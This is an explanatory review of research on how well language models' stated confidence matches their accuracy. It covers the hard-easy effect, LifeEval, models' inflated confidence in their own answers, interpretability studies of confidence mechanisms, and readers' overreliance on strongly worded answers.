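When a question has several valid answers and the tester has a complete list of them, the natural measure is coverage, the share of valid answers that the model produces over repeated attempts. If a problem has six valid answers and ten attempts produce four of them, coverage is 67%.

Coverage depends on the number of attempts. Even a model that picked evenly among the six would produce about five different ones in ten attempts, on average. A model could also achieve full coverage by listing every answer it can generate, so coverage should be reported with the share of answers that are valid.

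Coverage doesn't measure how often each answer appears. A model that gives one valid answer 95 times in 100 and each of the others once has the same coverage as a model that gives them all equally often. To distinguish such models, Hu and colleagues suggest grouping answers that have the same meaning, then comparing the distribution of sampled answers with a reference distribution. This comparison is informative only if the reference suits the task. Equal frequencies are a reasonable target if the task asks for a random valid answer, but a person asking for a headache drug doesn't need the model to name each drug equally often.

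The measures differ in the question they answer and in what the tester has to know.

| Measure | Question it answers | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | How far is confidence from accuracy, on average? | Which answers are right |
| Signed overconfidence | Is confidence too high or too low overall? | Which answers are right |
| AUROC | Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | Which answers are right |
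| Brier score, one answer | How good are the confidences, counting both calibration and discrimination? | Which answers are right |
| Brier or logarithmic score, all hypotheses | How good is the whole distribution? | Which hypothesis is true |
| KL divergence | How far is the model from what the evidence supports? | The exact posterior |
| Sum over exclusive options | Can the numbers be probabilities at all? | That exactly one option is true |
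| Coverage | How many of the valid answers does the model find? | The full list of valid answers |

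## Eleven models tested on exam questions and lifespans

Michael and colleagues gave eleven language models six sets of questions and compared the confidence the models stated with how often they were right. The researchers preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

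Five of the eleven are reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study classifies the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025.

### The six question sets

| Set | Task | Questions analysed | What the model states |
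|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | Confidence in its answer |
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 995 | A probability for every option |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance test, four options | 173 | A probability for every option |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test, five options | 86 | A probability for every option |
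| HaluEval | Judging an answer that the researchers supply | 1,790 | Confidence in that answer |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | The chance that the guess is within a given number of years |

For the three multiple-choice sets, models were asked to give up to 100 words of reasoning, one chosen answer, and a probability for every option, with the probabilities summing to 1. The sample reply to a question about the powerhouse of the cell gives mitochondria a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest among the other three options. The study scores only the largest probability, so its results concern the calibration of the top answer.

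The team kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a readable reply, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. If the hardest questions were the most likely to produce unreadable replies, the remaining ones are easier than the test as a whole.

### Too sure on hard sets, not sure enough on easy ones

The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Pooling the paper's per-model results over all 6,298 questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same nine-point gap. Averaged over the eleven models, the gap differs greatly between question sets.

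| Set | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The LSAT average describes none of the models well. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models solved 95% to 97% of the 86 puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. Of these four, o3 was underconfident by 15 points and the other three were overconfident by less than 5. The remaining seven models solved only 37% on average but stated 78% confidence, so they were overconfident by an average of 41 points. The same puzzles were easy for four models and hard for seven, so difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the question.

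The "accuracy" of 52% on HaluEval is the share of supplied answers that were true, so no model could change it. The prompt told the model that it had written the answer itself and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. A model that could tell every true answer from every false one would average 52% confidence, and o3 came close at 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so its average confidence in the false answers was at least 91%.

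On SciQ and SAT-EN, every model except the smaller Llama was underconfident. Some underconfidence is unavoidable when accuracy is 96%, because confidence can then be at most four points too high but may be far too low. Having to give a probability for every option might also have lowered the highest one, but the LSAT prompt had the same requirement, and overconfidence was largest there.

### LifeEval and the life table

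Exam sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The true probability comes from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which lists how many of 100,000 newborn Americans would still be alive at each age under the death rates of 2022. If l(x) is the number alive at age x, then for someone who has reached age a, a guess of k is within r years with probability

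[l(k − r) − l(k + r + 1)] / l(a)

Suppose the question is about a man who has reached 25, and the model guesses he will die at 78 and states a 35% chance of being within five years. The guess is within five years if he dies at any age from 73 to 83. Of 100,000 newborn boys, 97,963 are alive at 25, 64,379 at 73 and 35,557 at 84. So 28,822 of the 97,963 who reach 25 die in that range, which is 29.4%. The model is overconfident by 5.6 percentage points.

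A guess of 85 would have been better, with a 34.7% chance of being within five years. Men aged 25 die at 76 on average, but early deaths pull that average down, and the most common ages at death are in the mid-eighties. LifeEval compares the model's confidence with the probability that its own guess is correct, so a model that guesses badly can still be well calibrated. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

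| Range | Probability that a guess of 78 is right | Best guess | Probability that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| Within 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| Within 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| Within 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

On one of the easiest questions, a guess that a man who has already reached 80 will die at 90 is almost certain to be within 20 years. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time across all the questions.

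At the narrowest range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. At the widest, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability therefore rose by 82 points between the two, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

The weak response came mostly from the chat models.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
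|---|---|---|
| Probability that the guess was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The hard-easy coefficient is the slope of a line that predicts overconfidence from difficulty. For a model that guesses well, it is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and 1 if confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest coefficient, 0.053. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the chat models' higher ECE came from their confidence, not from poorer knowledge of lifespans.

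The life table is public, and some models may have learned it in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each reply's written reasoning for specific values from the table. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% from the two Claude Sonnets. Among replies without such evidence, average ECE was still 0.044 for reasoning models, against 0.133 for chat models. But the figures for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each rest on 45 replies or fewer. Claude Sonnet 3.7's ECE of 0.037 is better evidence because it rests on 692 of the model's 751 replies.

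Good calibration on LifeEval did not carry over to other tasks. On the LSAT puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 81% confidence and was right 42% of the time. The uncertainty in LifeEval is about how long people live, and a model can calculate it from population statistics, whereas in a logic puzzle the model has to estimate the chance that its own reasoning is wrong.

### Explanations of the hard-easy effect

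The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is statistical. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but cannot tell which are which. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who separates the questions will find it 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. A model that can judge difficulty, but only imprecisely, shows a milder version of the same effect. A hard-easy effect does not by itself prove that a model is miscalibrated.

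Sorting questions by the models' own results can also exaggerate the effect. Some questions count as hard only because the models were unlucky on them, and bad luck lowers accuracy without lowering confidence. LifeEval avoids this problem because it bases difficulty on the life table. Its prompts also stated the person's age and sex and the width of the range, so the models didn't have to guess how hard a question was. The effect in LifeEval is therefore a real failure to adjust confidence to information in the prompt.

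Noise alone does not fully explain the overconfidence, however. It pulls confidence towards the middle, making it too high on some questions and too low on others, but the chat models' confidence on LifeEval was 14 points too high on average. Michael and colleagues offer two other reasons for overconfidence in general. Models may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, and training on human ratings may favour confident answers if people prefer them.

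Other psychologists explain people's overconfidence by their desire to think well of themselves. Language models have no obvious self-esteem to protect, and even if they did, estimating a stranger's lifespan would be unlikely to threaten it. So the hard-easy effect can probably arise without this motive, which also doesn't explain underconfidence on easy questions. The motive may still matter in people. It may also influence the models indirectly, because they learn from text by people who may have exaggerated their own certainty.

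LifeEval cannot show why confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. A model might estimate difficulty noisily, start from a habitual level of confidence and adjust too little, or imitate the way people report probabilities. The chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their replies, as people tend to do, but rounding to the nearest 5% is far too small an error to produce a 25-point gap. Asking the same question many times in different words would help separate the first two explanations, because the stated confidence should vary if the estimates are noisy but stay nearly constant if the model starts from a habitual level.

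### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Don Moore, who co-wrote the study, and the economist Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in 2008. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, overplacement means exaggerating how well you did compared with others, and overprecision means being too certain of a belief.

Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 test questions right. It estimates that it got 12 right, is 95% sure this estimate is correct to within one question, and believes other test-takers averaged 10 when they averaged 17. It has underestimated its score and is overprecise about the estimate. It also shows overplacement, because it believes it did better than average when it did worse.

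Asking a model how sure it is of a single answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Michael and colleagues suggest asking the model to estimate its score on the whole test and say how certain it is of that estimate. The LifeEval results suggest that the models did not simply believe in too narrow a spread of lifespans, because that would have made their confidence too high at every range, and at 20 years it was too low.

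*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested overplacement by prompting models to answer questions and state their confidence as a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, then comparing the overconfidence of these personas with the model's own. The comparison only tests how a model imagines other people, so measuring real overplacement also requires real people's scores.

Moore has designed such a comparison, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. People and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own performance and that of others, so the study can measure all three kinds of overconfidence. The platform collected forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026, ahead of the results. In a smaller comparison, *ConfidenceBench*, two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester.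 One tester is weak evidence about people in general, and the Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration.

### Models from 2026

Many newer models are still overconfident on hard questions, though some are close to calibrated and others are underconfident on particular tests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' estimates of their own success with their accuracy on standard and hard tasks. When it based the estimates on how much effort the models thought a task required, all twelve models' estimates were higher relative to their accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones, by 13 points on average. The model it labels GPT was overconfident by 2 points on standard tasks and 26 on hard ones, while Claude was underconfident by 17 and 6 points respectively.

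*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, found that they were similarly poor at judging difficulty. The models identified the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 expert-level questions, provides the largest set of current figures. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. In early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. The leading entry now has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

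Much of that improvement would have happened even if the models had never lowered their confidence. A model that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy, so its error would fall as its accuracy rose. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's results for several models as of May 2026, which can be compared with this baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
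|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than a model that was always certain, while GPT-5.4 Pro did considerably better at similar accuracy. Another entry on Scale's leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of only 20%, so a model can avoid high overconfidence even on very hard questions.

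The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of questions. Its writers had to submit questions that several leading models of the time failed, which favours cases where a model is confidently wrong. Some official answers may also be mistaken. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model that gives the right answer to such a question with high confidence counts as overconfident.

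The same version lists Claude Opus 4.6 with 34% accuracy and a calibration error of 46%, which must come mainly from overconfidence. On *ConfidenceBench*, the same model was underconfident on all four types of question and had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. This difference fits the hard-easy effect if *ConfidenceBench* was the easier test for the model, as its low Brier score suggests. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration on *ConfidenceBench*, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

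Calibration also still differs widely between developers' models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Burying the evidence barely changed either figure. With buried evidence, only five of its 123 answers had confidence below 90%, and one of those five was right, so its lower confidence ratings were informative. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

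Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a version of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model chose 100 that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they helped to identify which conjectures it would settle. That is a respectable result given that the model had already left out the conjectures it thought it was least likely to settle. But AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it cannot show whether the model was overconfident.

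## Models rating their own answers

A model's confidence in an answer it has just given may depend both on how good the answer looks and on the fact that the model gave it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these two effects by presenting the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, whether it was right or wrong.

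### The same answer from the model or from the user

A chat is a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The assistant's messages look to the model like its own earlier replies, even if a researcher wrote them.

The main experiment used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In the own-answer version, the user asks the question, the assistant replies with one of the options, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the user-answer version, a single user message contains the question, the options and the same answer, and asks about "the answer". The researchers put each of the four options in the answer slot in turn, so every question produced four ratings per version.

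They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Each model gave its confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the six models.

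| Measure | Extra confidence in own answer | ECE, user's answer | ECE, own answer | Brier, user's answer | Brier, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.190 | 0.288 | 0.208 | 0.297 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.429 | 0.608 | 0.352 | 0.547 |
| Seven phrases | 27 points | 0.240 | 0.501 | 0.181 | 0.433 |

Confidence rose for every model on every measure, but the amount varied widely. Stated percentages rose by 1.5 points in the larger Llama and 35 points in the larger Qwen3.

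Calibration was poor in both versions. Exactly one in four of the rated answers was correct, so a model that ignored the question and gave every option 25% would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. In the table, only the average for phrases in the user-answer version is better than this Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduces the overconfidence, but much of it remains.

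Models often agree too readily with users (sycophancy), but that would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. The researchers propose that a model treats its own output as reliable, on the assumption that it would have answered differently if it had been unsure. The experiment cannot fully isolate this cause because the wording of the question changed along with the speaker. Also, the model had not chosen most of the answers presented as its own, since it would have picked at most one of the four options. The effect was largest for wrong answers, some of which received almost no confidence when attributed to the user but up to 60% when attributed to the model.

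The effect also appeared when models judged a single answer to an arithmetic problem, a question about a common misconception, or an MMLU question without its answer options. Average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for their own answers, depending on the task and the measure. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in its own MMLU answers.

### Totals above 100%

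Only one of the four options is right, so the confidences in them should total 100%. For the models' own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% with P(True) to 315% with stated percentages. For the user's answers, it ranged from 135% to 243%.

The models saw all four options each time, but they gave each rating in a separate conversation and did not see their other ratings. The conversations also contained conflicting evidence, since the model had apparently answered A in one and B in the next. The six models answer 73% of these questions correctly on average. A model that knew its success rate and took each conversation at face value could give each option 73%, for a total of 292%, without contradicting itself, because the four ratings rest on different evidence. A user's answer can also count as evidence.

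The totals show overconfidence. The average rating was between 50% and 79% for the models' own answers and between 34% and 61% for the user's, although only 25% of the rated answers were right. But the totals do not show how a model would divide its belief among the four options when considering them together. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask for all four probabilities at once, with or without requiring them to sum to 100%, or use a Dutch-book test.

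### Answers the model had really chosen

An earlier experiment used answers that the model had chosen freely. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it. The second prompt could also include advice from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. They measured confidence by token probability, after correcting it to be well calibrated.

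When the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's average confidence in that answer was almost exactly what Bayes' rule required. When the answer was visible, average confidence was 21 points too high, although the model had learned nothing new. Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 13% of the time when the answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model (33% against 31%), so seeing an answer does not by itself explain the effect.

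The model tended to keep its own answers, but it usually abandoned an answer that was obviously wrong. In one task, the model only had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer about 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its real answers.

The same model also lowered its confidence too much when advice contradicted its answer. Suppose it is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence changed on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. When the advice agreed with the model, its confidence changed only 1.1 times as much as it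 should have. A model's confidence in an answer can therefore be too high when it sees that the answer is its own and too low after someone disputes it.

### Tracing overconfidence to parts of the network

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. They mainly studied two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

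For every wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the right one. Any difference in the network's activity between the two versions must come from the answer.

They then needed a single measure of confidence to trace, because a model can express high confidence with many different numbers. They took the average logit (the raw score that a network converts into a token probability) of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30. They kept only the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered this measure.

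The researchers then looked for the connections in the network that were responsible. For each connection, they multiplied the change in its signal between the two versions by the sensitivity of the confidence score to that signal. A connection with a large product may be driving confidence up. They ranked the network's components by adding up the products for each one. The components that proved to matter were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the ranking was similar across the three question sets.

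The result was checked by removing connections and measuring the confidence score again. Keeping only the top 3,000 of Qwen2.5-3B's 527,743 connections in this analysis preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 75% to 79% of the score.

Replacing a wrong answer with the right one changes its meaning, wording and length as well as its truth, so the researchers repeated the search in Qwen2.5-3B with other replacements as a control. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

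| Replacement | Example | Average change in confidence score | Top ten components in common with the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The right answer and the wrong ones lowered confidence by nearly the same amount. If these components responded to truth, the right answer should have lowered it less. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right.

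The conclusion is limited because the researchers had excluded cases in which inserting the right answer raised confidence, where the model seems to have recognised it. When they ran the same search on those cases, none of the top ten components was the same. So the study identifies one mechanism that raises confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct, but the model also has other mechanisms that raise confidence.

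Weakening the mechanism improved calibration. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions at the top ten components, and subtracted a fraction of it while the model was rating its answers. On one question set, subtracting half of it cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. Replacing the components' activity with a fixed average cut the ECE further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score of 0.161, which suggests that the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Gains on MMLU were smaller. Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts finished ratings using a sample of marked answers, achieved a lower ECE in all four comparisons, so the work is mainly useful for locating a cause of the miscalibration.

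The evidence on stated confidence is more favourable for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that the model assesses its answer as soon as it finishes writing it and stores the assessment at the line break that follows, before anyone asks for a rating. When the researchers copied the activity at that line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Activity there explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities. The ratings also partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71.

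### A stamp in one of three cases

A stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it is not in the black one. Is it in the yellow one? Two hypotheses remain and the evidence favours neither, so the right reply is that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the white case, the answer is yes.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 450 puzzles of this kind, 300 with an open answer and 150 with a settled one. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The stamp…", answer with the option to say "I don't know", or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It consistently expressed certainty when the answer was settled. When the answer was open, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the sentences, 27% of the answers where it could abstain, and 80% of the ratings.

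These percentages are not fully comparable. The first leaves out 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the premises. In the rating task, the model gave a number without first answering, and a model that was sure the puzzle had no definite answer might reasonably choose 5. However, the researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain, even a 4, which is generous for a hypothesis with a probability of one half.

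To see how the model represents certainty, the researchers used transcoders, tools that describe the activity in a layer as a combination of many features. Uncertainty depended on very few features. Silencing 20 features cut the model's accuracy from 99% to 0% on open puzzles that it had previously completed with words like "might". Silencing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on the settled puzzles.

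Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to certainty, with support from many features active in both kinds of puzzle, and that a small group of uncertainty features has to override this default. When the uncertainty features are too weakly active, the model writes "is". They made up 17% of the relevant activity when the model made errors, compared with 30% when it expressed uncertainty correctly.

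Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence task, 30 of 82 in the abstention task and only 1 of 241 in the rating task. In the rating task, the model gave the number 5 an average probability of 95% before the change. The features that produce "might" therefore also contribute to "I don't know" but hardly affect the numerical rating. A correction that makes a model's wording more cautious may not lower the confidence rating it gives. The researchers strengthened the features only in cases they knew to be errors, so these results do not show how often the change would make the model express doubt about a settled answer.

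### Small models and short questions

The two studies that trace overconfidence inside a network used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and one of these models, Qwen3-4B, had its reasoning mode switched off. Small models may be unusually bad at converting internal information about their accuracy into a confidence score. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models' stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but simple classifiers using the models' internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

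Larger models can still be badly overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six well-known models tried to match three answers to their authors' ages. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than chance. Three others, including DeepSeek V4, did about as well as random guessing but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%.

Answer length also matters. When a model answers a factual question in one word, it is clear what it chose and where in the text, but a diagnosis or forecast may develop over several paragraphs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also examined Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and found that information about confidence was spread across its written reasoning, so disrupting the activity just after the answer had much less effect. Changing a few components at one position might therefore have less effect in a reasoning model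 than it did in Llama-3.2-3B. The own-answer experiments also used only questions with a definite right answer, and it is unknown whether the effect is larger or smaller when the evidence leaves several answers open.

### Strong wording and the readers who rely on it

Most people never see a numerical rating and have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often readers rely on them. The researchers asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages and told them to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty. Native or fluent speakers sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong, where strong meant nearly absolute certainty, such as "I am 100% sure". Classifiers trained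 on these judgements sorted the Llama models' expressions.

Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. The table compares these rates with each model's overall error rate in the four languages where the researchers also tested readers.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
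| GPT-4o, all answers wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers wrong | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded answers wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Readers relying on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

GPT-4o's strong wording was a useful signal of accuracy, but an error rate of 11% to 16% is too high for answers worded as nearly certain. The smaller Llama's wording was almost useless as a signal. In German, the model did no better than guessing among the four options, and its strongly worded answers were as inaccurate as the rest.

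These models date from 2024, but newer ones also use hedging words inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. A model might use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, so they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing each phrase. They measured confidence in a sentence by how many repeated answers did not contradict it.

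Confidence in individual sentences ranged widely, but the averages for different phrases were close together and shifted between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average on one set of questions to predict GPT-5's confidence in other sentences with that phrase, the typical error was 11 points on the same set and 26 points on a different one. Most models appeared to rank their phrases consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. A hedge from such a model indicates some doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is little guide to how much.

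To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, using weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers. But the same people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, which offset the benefit of the extra hedging.

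Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, this chance ranged from 7% in English to 12% in Japanese, and for the smaller Llama from 25% to 55%. These estimates are rough because they combine errors on exam questions with reliance on geography answers. They also hold only if readers rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, but a reader who saw the full answer might notice a mistake.

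Asking models to hedge more would help only if they hedged on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. They rarely state their confidence unless prompted, and readers rely on plain statements such as "The answer is…" even more than on strongly worded ones.

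## Asking for a probability on every candidate answer

A confidence score for one answer doesn't show how probable the model considers the others. Researchers can instead ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* compares three requests: one answer with a confidence, the two best guesses with a probability each, and a full distribution over the possible answers, which is the only one whose probabilities have to sum to 1.

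With multiple-choice questions, the distribution covers the listed options. With open questions, the prompt asks for fewer than five candidates and always includes "None of the above", which covers the probability of any answer the model has not named. In all three cases, the researchers score the answer with the highest probability.

### One question, three replies

One multiple-choice question asks for the missing words in a summary of advertising rules. The missing words are what adverts must not encourage or cause, and the kind of offence they must avoid. A model gave these replies.

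| Option | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: unsafe practices, distress, fear, serious | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| E: unsafe practices, wants, jealousy, serious | | | 0.15 |
| H: unsafe practices, wants, fear, trivial | | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B: unsafe practices, distress, joy, trivial | | | 0.05 |
| Five options starting with "safe practices" | | | 0.10 in total |
| Total | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

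The two guesses total 130%, so they cannot both be probabilities of mutually exclusive answers. The distribution is coherent. It also includes option E, which the two-guess reply did not mention and which fits better than H because it specifies a "serious" offence.

But the working behind the distribution is mostly arithmetic. The model calls option I "Strongly correct" yet gives it only 0.60, and keeps that number while adjusting the others. It first leaves nothing for the five weakest options, then gives them 0.05 each, which brings the total to 1.15, and finally cuts them to 0.02 each. If option I is right, a probability of 0.98 on it also gets a better Brier score than 0.60, so the comparison needs many questions.

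### Results for large and small models

The researchers used three multiple-choice sets: the medical exam MedQA, the much harder medical exam MedXpertQA, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The two open-ended sets were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for diagnoses in 644 clinical cases that GPT-5 could solve. The table gives averages over the sets of each type for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

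| Model and request | Accuracy, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice | Accuracy, open | ECE, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 72.0% | 0.263 | 67.2% | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 71.3% | 0.178 | 64.8% | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 71.4% | 0.136 | 66.9% | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B, one answer | 53.5% | 0.425 | 30.3% | 0.630 |
| Qwen3-4B, two guesses | 54.5% | 0.393 | 31.0% | 0.570 |
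| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 54.5% | 0.202 | 32.4% | 0.331 |

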